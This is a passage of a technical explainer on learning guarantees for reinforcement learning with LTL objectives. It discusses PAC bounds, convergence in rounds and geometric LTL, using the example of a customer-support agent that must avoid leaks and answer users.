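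For an agent that talks to the public, a lower bound is as hard to justify as a list of impossible transitions. It would mean that in every situation, a leak is either impossible or at least as likely as the bound. If the bound is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds.

An algorithm can also report how good its policy is instead of guaranteeing a fixed accuracy. Yang and colleagues describe one that takes a time budget and returns a policy with an error bound ε. After a million presses without effect on the two-button screen, the algorithm could justify only ε = 1, a bound that holds for every policy.

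*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that an algorithm can converge to the best satisfaction probability for every LTL formula without extra knowledge of the environment, though without bounding how long this takes. This settles the fourth open problem posed by Alur and colleagues. The algorithm translates the formula into an average reward and then runs a PAC algorithm for discounted rewards in rounds. Round k uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². The expected number of failed rounds is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. The paper proves that from some round on, every policy the algorithm returns is optimal.

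Nobody can tell from the data when that round has arrived, because it depends on the unknown probabilities. A company that releases its support agent after round 1,000 has no guarantee about the policy it releases. Translating the formula into an average reward can't remove this limitation, since average rewards have no general PAC guarantee either.

### Geometric LTL

The remaining workaround is to change the objective. Littman and colleagues propose geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator can expire at random. With an expiry probability of 0.01 per step, "eventually answer" means answering before the operator expires, and "never leak" means not leaking before it expires. A random expiry needs less memory than a fixed deadline of 100 steps, because the agent doesn't have to count steps.

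For the four policies in the first table, the probabilities of satisfying the geometric version of `G ¬leak` are 1, 0.9999, 0.5025 and 0.01, which are the discounted rewards divided by 100. The probability no longer jumps at α = 0, and a policy with a one-in-a-million risk per step now scores far higher than one with a 1% risk per step.

Geometric LTL still has memory, unlike an ordinary reward for each state. Littman and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a grid of 25 cells that must avoid blue cells until it reaches a red cell, and then go to a green cell. When a wall of blue cells stands in the way, the best policy goes around the wall to reach red and then through it to reach green. Adding the formula's memory increases the number of states from 25 to 98.

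*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows why such an objective can have a finite-sample guarantee. An objective has this guarantee if, for any tolerance, some fixed number of initial steps determines a run's value to within that tolerance. `G ¬leak` fails this test because a run can be clean for a million steps and then leak, which changes its value from 1 to 0. In the geometric version with an expiry probability of 0.01, the first 459 steps determine the value to within 0.01. The paper also proves PAC guarantees for discounted reward machines and for an LTL-based objective with two discount factors.

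However, this guarantee is of little use on the two-button screen when p is one in a billion. The correct button satisfies the geometric version of `F answer` with a probability of only about one in ten million, because the operator nearly always expires first, and the wrong button satisfies it with probability 0. Both policies are therefore almost optimal for the substitute, and a learner meets its guarantee without gathering any evidence. But if it settles on the wrong button, it will eventually shut the service down with probability 1, so it satisfies the original formula with probability 0 when 1 was possible.

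The substitute can also favour the wrong policy even when the learner knows every probability. Littman and colleagues note that their policies tend to satisfy a formula quickly, before an operator expires. In the earlier choice between a bot and a queue, an expiry probability of 0.01 gives the same values as a discount factor of 0.99. The agent therefore chooses the bot when q is 0.01, although the queue is certain to produce an answer.

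A lower expiry probability brings the substitute closer to the formula but makes it harder to learn. With an expiry probability of 0.0001, the agent chooses the queue when q is 0.01 but still chooses the bot when q is 0.0001. Determining a run's value to within 0.01 then requires its first 46,050 steps.
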